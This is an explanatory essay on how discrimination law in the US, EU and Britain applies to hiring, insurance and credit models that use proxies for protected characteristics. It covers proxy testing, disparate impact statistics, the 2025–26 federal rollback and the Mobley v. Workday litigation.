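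*Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) describes two ways that a model's use of a stand-in for a protected characteristic can be direct discrimination. In the first, the model uses a criterion so closely tied to a protected ground that using it is inherently discriminatory. If a hiring model gives a lower score for the name of a girls' school than for a boys' school, the employer discriminates directly, just as it would if its staff deducted five points by hand. In the second, the model learns prejudice from past decisions. A manager who marks women down without realising it discriminates directly, and the paper argues that the same must be true of a model that prefers men's traits because biased managers hired mostly men in the past.

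Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool might have used both a protected characteristic and a stand-in for it. According to *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, the tool penalised CVs that included the word "women's", which could appear in the name of a college or a sports team. It had learned from CVs that Amazon received over ten years, mostly from men.

Whether discrimination is direct or indirect matters because a defendant generally cannot defend direct discrimination as justified. Suppose a ride-hailing company checks drivers' identities with facial recognition that fails more often for Black drivers. The company can argue that it has no other practical way to keep passengers safe, but that argument is relevant only if the discrimination is indirect. Kelly-Lyth thinks it is artificial to deny that these drivers are at a disadvantage because of their race, but she accepts that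 existing interpretations of direct discrimination do not seem to cover them.

One objection to the wider view is that British courts have generally required a stand-in to correspond exactly to the protected ground, and few learned patterns do. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) raises this point about systems that flag a case for extra checks when the model's prediction is uncertain. These systems may flag one ethnic group more often, but the paper treats this as at most indirect discrimination because uncertainty is not a close enough stand-in for ethnicity.

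Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose an even narrower definition, under which people discriminate directly when they regard the victim's protected characteristic as a reason for the adverse treatment. An employer that does not know what its model has learned does not regard anyone's sex as a reason, so it would not discriminate directly. But this definition is hard to reconcile with *James*, where the council did not regard Mr James's sex as a reason to charge him.

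It can also be hard to tell learned prejudice from merit. Kelly-Lyth imagines a model that predicts sales and favours people who speak slowly and use active verbs. These habits may help to sell things, or men may have them more often and clients may prefer men. In the second case, the model is predicting who is a man, and EU law does not accept customers' preferences as an excuse.

Case law firmly supports the argument about inherently discriminatory criteria but gives much less support to the argument about learned prejudice. Weerts and colleagues, who include all three people who first proposed the learned-prejudice argument, set it aside because judges have developed no clear test for unconscious bias that could apply to a machine. The nearest precedent may be the finding against St George's, whose program copied its selectors' decisions. But that program explicitly estimated applicants'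 race, while a modern model may have no such step.

### Deleting the column and testing what remains

Removing the protected characteristic from a model's inputs is sometimes called "fairness through unawareness". It often fails because a model can effectively reconstruct the missing characteristic from the remaining features, as *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) explains. In a segregated city, for example, a person's postcode reveals a lot about their ethnicity.

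A developer can check whether the other features act as a stand-in for a protected characteristic by training a second model to predict the characteristic from them. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one that makes the decisions, so that it can find the same kinds of patterns. The developer trains the second model on some of the applicants, tests it on the rest and compares its accuracy with simple guessing.

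Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and their data include the school they attended and the year they left. One school, Hillside, used to admit only girls, and its first boys left in 2005.

| Applicants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Hillside, left before 2005 | 60 | 0 |
| Hillside, left in 2005 or later | 70 | 70 |
| Other schools | 370 | 430 |

The second model does best by guessing "woman" for everyone who left Hillside before 2005 and "man" for everyone else. It is right about 60 + 70 + 430 = 560 people, or 56%, which is barely better than the 50% it would get by guessing "man" every time. But the school and the year together are an exact proxy, though neither is by itself, so if the hiring model deducts points from people who left Hillside before 2005, everyone who loses points is a woman. A developer who looked only at the 56% figure might miss this and conclude that the data reveal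 little about sex.

Real data can hide exact proxies in the same way. Weerts and colleagues looked for stand-ins for sex in Adult, the popular dataset from a 1994 American survey. They measured how much each feature reveals about sex on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The highest score was only 0.271, for a feature that records a person's relationship to the householder. The counts for individual categories are much more revealing:

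| Relationship | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |

A developer therefore needs to search for small groups in which the prediction is nearly perfect. But anyone who tries thousands of combinations will find some that match a protected group by chance.

A hiring model may ignore a feature that perfectly predicts a protected characteristic, so the feature's predictive power alone does not prove discrimination. Weerts and colleagues call a feature's ability to predict the characteristic "proxy capacity" and the model's reliance on that feature "proxy use". To test for proxy use, a developer can change "wife" to "husband" in a woman's record and see whether her score rises. This is much harder with photographs, where no single pixel stands for skin colour. The proxy must have had a significant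 influence on the worse outcome, but it does not have to be the only cause.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a related test for insurers, who often use regression, a method that gives each feature a numerical weight. The analyst fits the pricing model without the protected characteristic, then fits it again with the characteristic included and compares the other weights. If living in a certain area adds $100 to a premium in the first version and $30 in the second, the other $70 came from the area's association with the protected group. The paper suggests using the test to meet the New York insurance regulator's demand that insurers show their data do not serve as a proxy for protected classes. Like the prediction check, the test requires data on the protected characteristic, which insurers often lack.

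### From pension age to postcode

These statistics cannot settle how close a stand-in must be to a protected characteristic for its use to be direct discrimination. In Britain, everyone the stand-in disadvantages must have the characteristic, but it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. In Eastleigh, men of 66 swam free, but only men had to pay because of the difference in pension ages.

Pregnancy meets the same test, since most women are not pregnant at any given time but only women were in Elisabeth Dekker's position. The US Supreme Court had reasoned the other way in 1976, when it allowed General Electric to exclude pregnancy from its sickness benefits, partly because people who are not pregnant include women as well as men. Congress overrode the decision with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act in 1978.

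The Court of Justice of the EU has gone a little further than the British courts. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a workplace ban on all visible signs of belief is not direct discrimination, because it applies to everyone. A ban on large, conspicuous signs may be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Such a ban would also affect someone who wears a large political badge, so it does not correspond exactly to religion. Weerts and colleagues suggest that the Court looks for a necessary connection rather than a strong correlation. For example, a Muslim woman can say that she would not wear a headscarf but for her religion.

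A neighbourhood has no such necessary connection with ethnicity, but using it as a criterion can still be direct discrimination. In a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the electricity company CHEZ put meters on poles six or seven metres above the ground, where customers could not read them. In other districts it put them at normal height. The company said that people in the district tampered with meters and connected to the network illegally. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop there and was not Roma, complained.

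The Court of Justice held in 2015 that CHEZ's policy of mounting meters high up in the district would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had adopted it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most of the residents. It left that decision to the Bulgarian court, but told it to consider that CHEZ had reportedly blamed the tampering mainly on Roma people and had for years imposed the high meters on everyone in the district, whether or not they had tampered with a meter. If ethnicity was not the reason, the policy was still indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it. Among other things, CHEZ would have to show that no less harmful measure would have protected the network.

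The same postcode can therefore lead to either kind of claim, depending on why the company uses it. An insurer that picks a postcode because of who lives there discriminates directly. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call this masking. If the insurer's model links the postcode to more insurance claims by itself, they would usually classify the result as indirect discrimination, as the Dutch equality body did with Dazure's life insurance premiums. In the United States, the first case is disparate treatment, and the second can at most lead to liability for disparate impact. Illinois's separate rule on postcodes covers only employers.

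In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish borrower born in Bosnia lost on both direct and indirect discrimination, although country of birth may seem closer to ethnicity than a postcode does. The lender's rule applied to everyone born outside the EU and a few associated countries. The Court of Justice did not find that the rule put any particular ethnic group at a disadvantage, so the lender did not have to justify it. Gerards and Xenidis argue in *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* that the ruling leaves it uncertain how closely a proxy must be connected to a protected ground before EU law applies.

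The Court was more receptive in the Danish public housing case of December 2025. Danish law seeks to reduce public family housing in certain areas, according to the press release *Prohibition of discrimination* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). One condition for including an area is that "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of its residents for five years. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, considered this direct discrimination by ethnic origin, but the judges did not fully adopt that opinion (EU Law Analysis, 2026). They held that the criterion may amount to ethnic discrimination and left the Danish court to assess it (Agence Europe, *Public housing in Denmark*). A model with a feature for "non-Western" origin is thus at greater legal risk than one that uses country of birth, even if a developer derives the first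 from the second.

No court has set a percentage above which a statistical proxy becomes an exact one. Gerards and Xenidis have asked whether an overlap of 80% or 90% with a protected group would be enough. If Weerts and colleagues are right that the connection must be a necessary one, no percentage would be enough, and ordinary statistical proxies will still fall under the rules on indirect discrimination. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers in the United States could gradually develop caps on how much proxy power a variable may have.

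### Why an accurate model finds stand-ins

Some stand-ins predict an outcome well only because they are correlated with a protected characteristic that predicts it. Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for the use of these stand-ins. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to set prices and, as a result, charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are inherited and greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Members are more likely than other people to come from affected families. If the insurer knew every applicant's genetic risk, also knowing who belonged to the group would probably not improve its predictions, so membership is a proxy for genetic information.

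The higher price would also fall mostly on Black customers, but Prince and Schwarcz do not regard membership as a proxy for race. Membership would predict claims just as well if the insurer already knew everyone's race, so the racial disparity is a side effect. A Black customer could still have a disparate impact claim where the law allows one.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination is almost inevitable when the law forbids a model to use a trait that predicts the target and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. Training favors any pattern that reduces the model's errors. Without the trait, the most useful patterns left are often those that reveal it, and if the obvious ones are deleted, the model will rely on others. American law includes family medical history in its definition of genetic information, and *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes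 this broad definition as a way to stop insurers from using indirect indicators. Prince and Schwarcz expect a model without the family history to find hints in people's spending, location or television habits.

More data can also make a model less likely to use a stand-in for a protected characteristic. If men have more car accidents because they drive more aggressively, a device that records braking and speed measures the cause directly, and sex becomes less useful as a predictor. Without that data, a model may use part-time work as a stand-in for sex, because it is more common among women. The risk that a model will use a stand-in is greatest for traits that cause the outcome themselves, such as genetic variants.

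The prediction "almost inevitable" applies to models with a great deal of personal data. A lender that uses ten features may have no good stand-in for a protected characteristic. A feature can also be wrongly suspected of being a stand-in. Critics have long alleged that credit scores predict insurance claims because they stand in for race or income. Prince and Schwarcz consider this plausible but report that much of the evidence points to a different explanation, that people with good credit tend to be more careful.

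United States law treats unintentional proxy discrimination as a form of disparate impact, which state insurance laws generally do not recognise. Prince and Schwarcz therefore suggest letting insurers use only factors a regulator has approved, rather than any factor the law does not prohibit. This would stop a model from searching thousands of features for signs of a genetic condition, but it would also rule out some harmless features that nobody had thought to approve.

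### Permitted uses in insurance and credit

Insurers and lenders have strong commercial reasons to use protected grounds, and legislators have given them some exceptions. A 2004 EU directive required equal premiums for men and women in principle, but until 2012 member countries could allow differences where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate statistics supported them. Young men, for example, paid more for car insurance because they had more serious accidents.

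A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, challenged the exception. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. Although the statistics were accurate, the court objected that the exception had no end date and could have allowed unequal treatment indefinitely.

Insurers may still use features that correlate with sex. In its guidelines on the ruling, the European Commission accepted engine size as a factor in car insurance, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because it is a risk factor in its own right. It would not accept a driver's height or weight, which would predict accidents mainly because they correlate with sex. The Commission's distinction is close to Prince and Schwarcz's, but it is difficult to apply to a feature such as occupation. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared British car insurance quotes from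 before and after the ban and found that prices for young drivers had risen in mostly male occupations relative to mostly female ones.

Age has a much wider exception in Britain. The Equality Act allows providers of financial services, including banks and insurers, to treat customers differently by age. If they use age to assess a risk, they must base the assessment on relevant information from a source on which it is reasonable to rely. A travel insurer can therefore charge a 75-year-old more if claims data support the higher price. An employer that used age to predict sick leave would have to show that doing so was proportionate.

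Under Regulation B, American lenders may also use age in credit scoring, but not against applicants aged 62 or over. A scoring system that uses age must be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", which means that the lender has built it from data on real borrowers and regularly checks that it still works. If a system gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 20 points to those aged 30 to 45 and 30 points to those aged 46 to 61, it must give applicants aged 62 or over at least 30.

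A scoring system may thus deduct points from a 25-year-old for being young, however reliably she pays her bills, but not from a 70-year-old for being old, even if people of 70 default more often in the lender's data. A lender that trains a model with age as a feature must prevent it from learning that pattern. A loan officer who decides without a scoring system has less freedom with younger applicants and may consider age only where it bears on something specific, such as how long an applicant's income will last.

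## How the law tests unequal outcomes

An employer can keep protected characteristics and their close stand-ins out of its model and still reject one group far more often than another. The affected group may then have a claim for disparate impact in the United States or indirect discrimination in Europe. The two legal systems differ on how large the disadvantage must be and on who has to prove what. Since April 2025, the US federal government has been trying to stop the use of the disparate impact test.

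### *Griggs* and the 1991 statute

Until 1965, Duke Power let Black employees at its power station in Draper, North Carolina, work only in the labour department, where every job paid less than any job in the other departments. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require new employees in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests. They also needed a high-school diploma, which 34% of white men in the state had in 1960, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the diploma requirement were doing the same jobs well without one.

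In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Title VII prohibited both intentional discrimination and practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer could show that those practices were related to job performance. Duke Power could not show this for its diploma requirement or its tests, so they were unlawful even though the lower courts had found that the company had not meant to discriminate.

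Title VII did not yet contain the words "disparate impact", so the Court could later narrow the doctrine, and it did so in *Wards Cove* (1989). The case concerned Alaskan salmon canneries where the low-paid cannery workers were mostly non-white and the better-paid staff were mostly white. The Court held that comparing the two workforces proved little. Claimants had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity and disprove the employer's business reason for that practice.

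Congress reversed the second of these rulings in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote the test into Title VII. It now has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
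3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative with a smaller impact.

### A disparity caused by a specific practice

The claimant has to challenge the right stage of the hiring process. Connecticut used a written exam to decide which employees it would consider for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, against 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that the final result was fair to Black employees. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), because the people who failed the exam had lost their chance of promotion however many others were promoted. By the same reasoning, an employer cannot defend a biased screening model by showing that the group it eventually hired was balanced.

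The law is less clear about how specific a claimant has to be about a model. If an employer uses a model, a phone interview and a personality test, the claimant usually has to identify which of them caused the disparity. But the 1991 statute lets the claimant treat a decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A model that combines hundreds of features in ways that are hard to separate seems a good candidate for this exception. The claimant could then challenge the model as a whole without proving which feature caused the disparity.

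### How large the disparity has to be

Title VII does not say. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Courts more often ask whether the gap is too large to be a coincidence. They measure it in standard errors, a unit for the size of the differences that chance tends to produce:

gap in standard errors = (*p*A − *p*B) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)]

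Here *p*A and *p*B are the two groups' selection rates, *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the overall selection rate. Suppose a model selects 300 of 600 applicants from group A (50%) and 140 of 400 from group B (35%). The overall rate is 440 ÷ 1,000 = 44%, which makes the standard error 3.2 percentage points. The 15-point gap is therefore 4.7 standard errors. If the groups had equal chances of selection, a gap this large would occur about three times in a million.

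The impact ratio is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70, so both measures point to a disparate impact. They come apart when the number of applicants changes:

| Applicants in A and B | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 50% and 35% | 0.70 | Fails | 4.7 |
| 60 and 40 | 50% and 35% | 0.70 | Fails | 1.5 |
| 60,000 and 40,000 | 50% and 47% | 0.94 | Passes | 9.3 |

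In 1977 the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" is suspicious. Many lower courts start at two, and chance alone produces a larger gap about 5% of the time. If the gap among 100 applicants is 1.5 standard deviations, chance would produce one at least that large about one time in seven, so a court may well dismiss the claim unless the claimant can add figures from other years. Under the Guidelines, too, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

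Courts disagree about whether a small but statistically significant gap is enough to show disparate impact. In *Waisome* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York considered an exam for police sergeants that about 90% of white and 78% of Black candidates passed. The gap was 2.7 standard errors, but the ratio of the pass rates was 0.87, and the gap would not have been statistically significant if two more Black candidates had passed. The court held that this part of the selection process had no disparate impact. The appeals court in Boston reached the opposite result in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). The city's police tested officers' hair for drugs, and about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, against 0.3% of white ones. The pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99. The court held that claimants who showed statistical significance did not also have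 to show that the gap was large in practice.

*Jones* also shows a weakness in the four-fifths rule. The ratio of pass rates was close to 1, but Black officers failed more than four times as often as white officers. Someone who loses their job over the test would reasonably care more about the ratio of failure rates.

The four-fifths rule is a guideline for enforcement agencies, although developers sometimes treat it as the legal definition of disparate impact. Congress never enacted it, and the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, cannot make binding rules on what the statute prohibits. The Guidelines say only that agencies will "generally" follow the rule, and that smaller differences can count if they are both statistically and practically significant. Four justices wrote in *Watson* (1988) that courts had treated it as no more than a rule of thumb. An employer may lose with a ratio of 0.85,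 or have a lawful model with a ratio of 0.75 if it can justify the disparity.

Standard errors are also a poor definition. With 100,000 applicants, any gap above about two-thirds of a percentage point exceeds two standard errors. A company whose software screens millions of people will almost always find a statistically significant difference between groups, so the main dispute will be whether the difference is large enough to matter.

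### Business necessity and alternatives

An employer usually defends a test by validating it, which means presenting evidence that it measures something the job requires. The Guidelines recognise three ways to do this. The employer can show that scores predict performance at work, that the test resembles the work itself (as a typing test for typists does), or that the test measures a trait the job demands.

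Most hiring models would need the first kind of evidence, which is only as good as its measure of job performance. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill compared its employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors were judging. A model trained to predict managers' ratings has the same problem, as did the St George's program, which copied its selectors' decisions.

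Appeals courts have also differed on how strictly to read "business necessity". In Philadelphia, the transit police required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which almost 60% of men but only 12% of women managed. The appeals court held in 1999 that such a cut-off must reflect the minimum needed to do the job successfully. On that view, an employer has to defend the threshold *t* as well as the score, and showing that people with higher scores do somewhat better would not be enough. The transit police eventually won, after presenting more evidence about what officers had to do. Other courts have accepted looser justifications.

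At the third step, the claimant has to find an alternative that works as well for the employer but produces a smaller disparity. This has traditionally been difficult because few rejected applicants can afford to design and validate another exam. Models may make it easier, because an expert can retrain one and run it on the same applicants. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 applicants, the expert removes a feature for gaps in employment. The new model still selects 440 people, now 46% of group A and 41% of group B, and predicts performance equally well. The employer would have trouble justifying keeping the old model. Developers can also use algorithms that search for such alternatives automatically. But the claimant's expert needs access to the data, which courts may not grant.

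### The European and British test

EU law has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. A claimant has to show a "particular disadvantage", with statistics or in other ways. In *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters in a Roma district, the Court of Justice held that the disadvantage only has to fall particularly on people of a given ethnic origin, and need not be serious or especially obvious.

Earlier EU law had a stricter test, under which claimants had to show that a "considerably smaller" percentage of women than men could meet a condition. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), two women challenged a British rule that gave protection from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court of Justice did not think this difference was enough, but it added that a lesser disparity could count if it persisted for years. The House of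 Lords then held by a majority that this disparity had persisted long enough, though it accepted the government's justification. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.89, which would have passed the four-fifths rule.

A claimant in Britain does not have to explain why a test disadvantages their group. Home Office civil servants had to pass a skills test before they could be promoted, and candidates from ethnic minorities passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, for reasons nobody knew. The Court of Appeal thought the claimants had to establish the reason, but the UK Supreme Court held in *Essop* (2017) that they only had to show that the test caused the disadvantage. An employer could still defeat an individual's claim by proving that the person failed for an unrelated reason, such as arriving late. This precedent helps people rejected by a model, because often even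 its developer cannot explain why it gives one group lower scores.

In the example with 600 and 400 applicants, a European court would very probably ask the employer for a justification. It might also ask for one with 60 and 40 applicants if the claimant could point to something in the model likely to harm the group, such as a penalty for career breaks in a claim by women. The court's response to the three-point gap among 100,000 applicants is harder to predict. *CHEZ* suggests that a small disadvantage can be enough, but no court has settled how small.

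European and US law differ more in how they test the justification for a disparity than in how they test the disparity itself. A European employer has to show that no less harmful practice would have worked, while in the United States the claimant has to produce the alternative. European judges also weigh the harm against the benefit. The Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court that even if mounting electricity meters high up were the only way to prevent tampering, it would be unlawful if the disadvantages for residents were excessive. Title VII doesn't require this weighing, so an employer with a job-related model wins if there is no workable alternative, however large the disparity.

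| | United States, Title VII | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Size of disparity | No statutory threshold; courts often require statistical significance | No threshold; statistics are optional |
| Employer's defence | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | Legitimate aim, appropriate and necessary means |
| Less harmful alternative | Claimant must show one | Employer must show there was none |
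| Weighing harm against benefit | No | Yes |

### The federal withdrawal

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring). That September the EEOC told its staff to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints.

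Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in organisations that receive federal money, such as universities and police forces. The Justice Department's rules had extended the ban to unintentional disparate impact, but the department repealed those parts in December 2025. Individuals already could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, because the Supreme Court had ruled that out in 2001. Only federal agencies could enforce the disparate-impact rules, so when an agency repeals its own, nobody can enforce them at the organisations it funds.

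In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau revised Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, to reflect its view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The revised regulation also restricts lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. The Act does not mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers it. A rejected borrower can still ask a judge to read the Act differently, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation. But the Act protects lenders who follow the Bureau's rules in good faith, even if a court later finds those rules invalid, so a lender that stops checking its model for disparities now takes little risk under this Act. Mortgage lenders, however, are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 does cover disparate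 impact.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race.

The agencies have stopped enforcing the disparate-impact test, but they cannot remove it from Title VII. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (September 2026), issued by the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, says that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that disparate impact remains unlawful under federal and state civil rights laws. All fourteen attorneys general oppose the administration's policy, but business lawyers largely agree with them on this point. National Law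 Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), for example, notes that private claims and claims under state law survive.

| Law | Can individuals sue over disparate impact? | Who could end or restore such claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | Yes | Congress or the Supreme Court |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes, but courts disagree about job applicants | Congress or the Supreme Court |
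| Fair Housing Act | Yes | Congress or the Supreme Court |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Unsettled | Congress or the courts; an agency can shield lenders |
| Title VI (federally funded bodies) | No, since 2001 | Congress; agencies can change their own rules |
| State statutes | Depends on the state | State legislatures and courts, or Congress by overriding them |

Private lawsuits are an imperfect substitute for enforcement by the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court. Someone who wins a disparate-impact claim under Title VII can get the job or back pay, but not compensation for distress or punitive damages. Most rejected applicants would win too little to pay for a statistician, so lawyers have reason to take such cases only when they can represent many people at once.

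### The argument that the test is unconstitutional

The administration's main legal argument is in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion issued on 9 June by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The opinion starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or push others to do so. It argues that nearly every hiring requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that fears liability will adjust its decisions until the racial figures look acceptable. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better. The opinion argues that if the law makes employers liable for effects alone, the government is causing race-based decisions that the Constitution forbids it to make itself.

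The Office followed the principle of reading an ambiguous law in a way that keeps it constitutional, so it did not conclude that the 1991 statute is void. It proposed treating a disparate impact as evidence of hidden intent, an approach it borrowed from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court had read a similar limit into the Voting Rights Act. On this reading, an employer is liable only if the circumstances suggest a significant likelihood that it discriminated on purpose.

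Each step of the test becomes harder for the claimant. From her first filing, she must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. The employer needs only a reason that is "rational, convenient, or helpful". Requirements such as aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks count as job-related unless she proves otherwise. Her alternative must be equally effective, including in cost, and she loses if this is reasonably debatable. The Office also declared the EEOC's validation rules unlawful, noting that they set 34 "essential" requirements for documenting a single study of whether scores predict performance.

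On this reading, almost any hiring model would pass the second step, since a model that predicts performance only slightly better than chance is presumably "helpful". The third step might still cause employers trouble, because the cost and accuracy of a retrained model are much easier to measure than those of a new written exam, which leaves less to dispute.

Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the Office misdescribes the test, which has never required racial proportions, and offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. The statute contains the test, and the Supreme Court has applied it for decades. They add that the Office's opinions carry no special weight outside the executive branch.

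Kim and Johnson seem right about the evidence. The New Haven case shows that an employer can overreact to the fear of a lawsuit, but the Supreme Court ruled against the city, so that reaction is already unlawful under Title VII. The Office's opinion cites no data on how often employers behave this way. It is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court imposed liability although the lower courts had found no intent. The Office answers that the risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power was obvious, given its segregated jobs and the date it introduced the tests. That describes Duke Power fairly, but the Court did not rely on it.

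The 1991 statute is a further difficulty. Congress said it meant to restore the idea of business necessity from *Griggs* and the cases before *Wards Cove*. Even *Wards Cove* required a practice to serve the employer's goals "in a significant way", which is more than "helpful". The requirement that an alternative be "equally effective" is not in the statute either. The Office takes it from *Wards Cove*, but the statute requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. The phrase does predate *Wards Cove*, which took it from the previous year's opinion in *Watson*, but only four justices joined that opinion.

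The constitutional question is more open. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in the New Haven case that disparate impact and equal protection would eventually conflict, and the Court has since become more hostile to any official use of race. Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the Office's arguments when they are sued. If one of these cases reaches the Supreme Court, a majority could limit the test or strike it down, which no agency can do. The EEOC could, however, give employers a defence by formally adopting the Office's reading, because Title VII protects employers who rely in good faith on the EEOC's written opinions.

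The opinion treats age separately because age is not a suspect class. A law that pushes employers to consider age therefore raises no comparable constitutional problem.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent American lawsuit about a hiring model includes an age claim. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. Another company rejected him for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. In February 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

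Title VII and the statutes on age and disability apply to employers, and Workday argued that it only sells software. Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco hearing the case, rejected that argument in July 2024. In her order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), she pointed out that all three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A company that takes over a traditional task of employers, such as rejecting applicants, can therefore be liable, whether it uses people or software. Lin explained that a spreadsheet's maker is not liable if an employer uses it to sort applicants by date of birth and delete everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

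Lin also described a case in which nobody would be liable if the law did not cover vendors. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it do not know this. The employers would lack the intent needed for disparate treatment. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency. She also dismissed his claim that Workday itself discriminated on purpose, because he had alleged no facts to support it, but she allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed.

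Mobley's record of rejections helped him at that stage, when a judge must assume the allegations are true, but it would be weak evidence at trial. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the applicants cite a Workday witness's figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, roughly one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. Among millions of applicants, many would have such a run without any discrimination.

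In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her view that common evidence could show whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on this age group, however much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. The collective covers only people whom Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (2026) explains that it excludes anyone rejected purely on criteria the employer chose, because Workday's role is then like that of the spreadsheet maker.

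Three more applicants have joined Mobley as named plaintiffs, and the judge made several rulings on their claims in 2026:

- On 6 March she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts, in other parts of the country, have decided the opposite.
- On 22 June she allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that Workday is directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whatever happens to its customers.
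- In the same ruling she allowed a disability claim based on stand-ins for illness, such as medical leave, and dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.
- In early July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a list of its reports on the case, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling on age.

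The grounds at issue are therefore race, for Black applicants, and sex, age and disability. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind the judge on race or sex, and it does not address age. But the age statute is easier on defendants because an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is a lower standard than business necessity.

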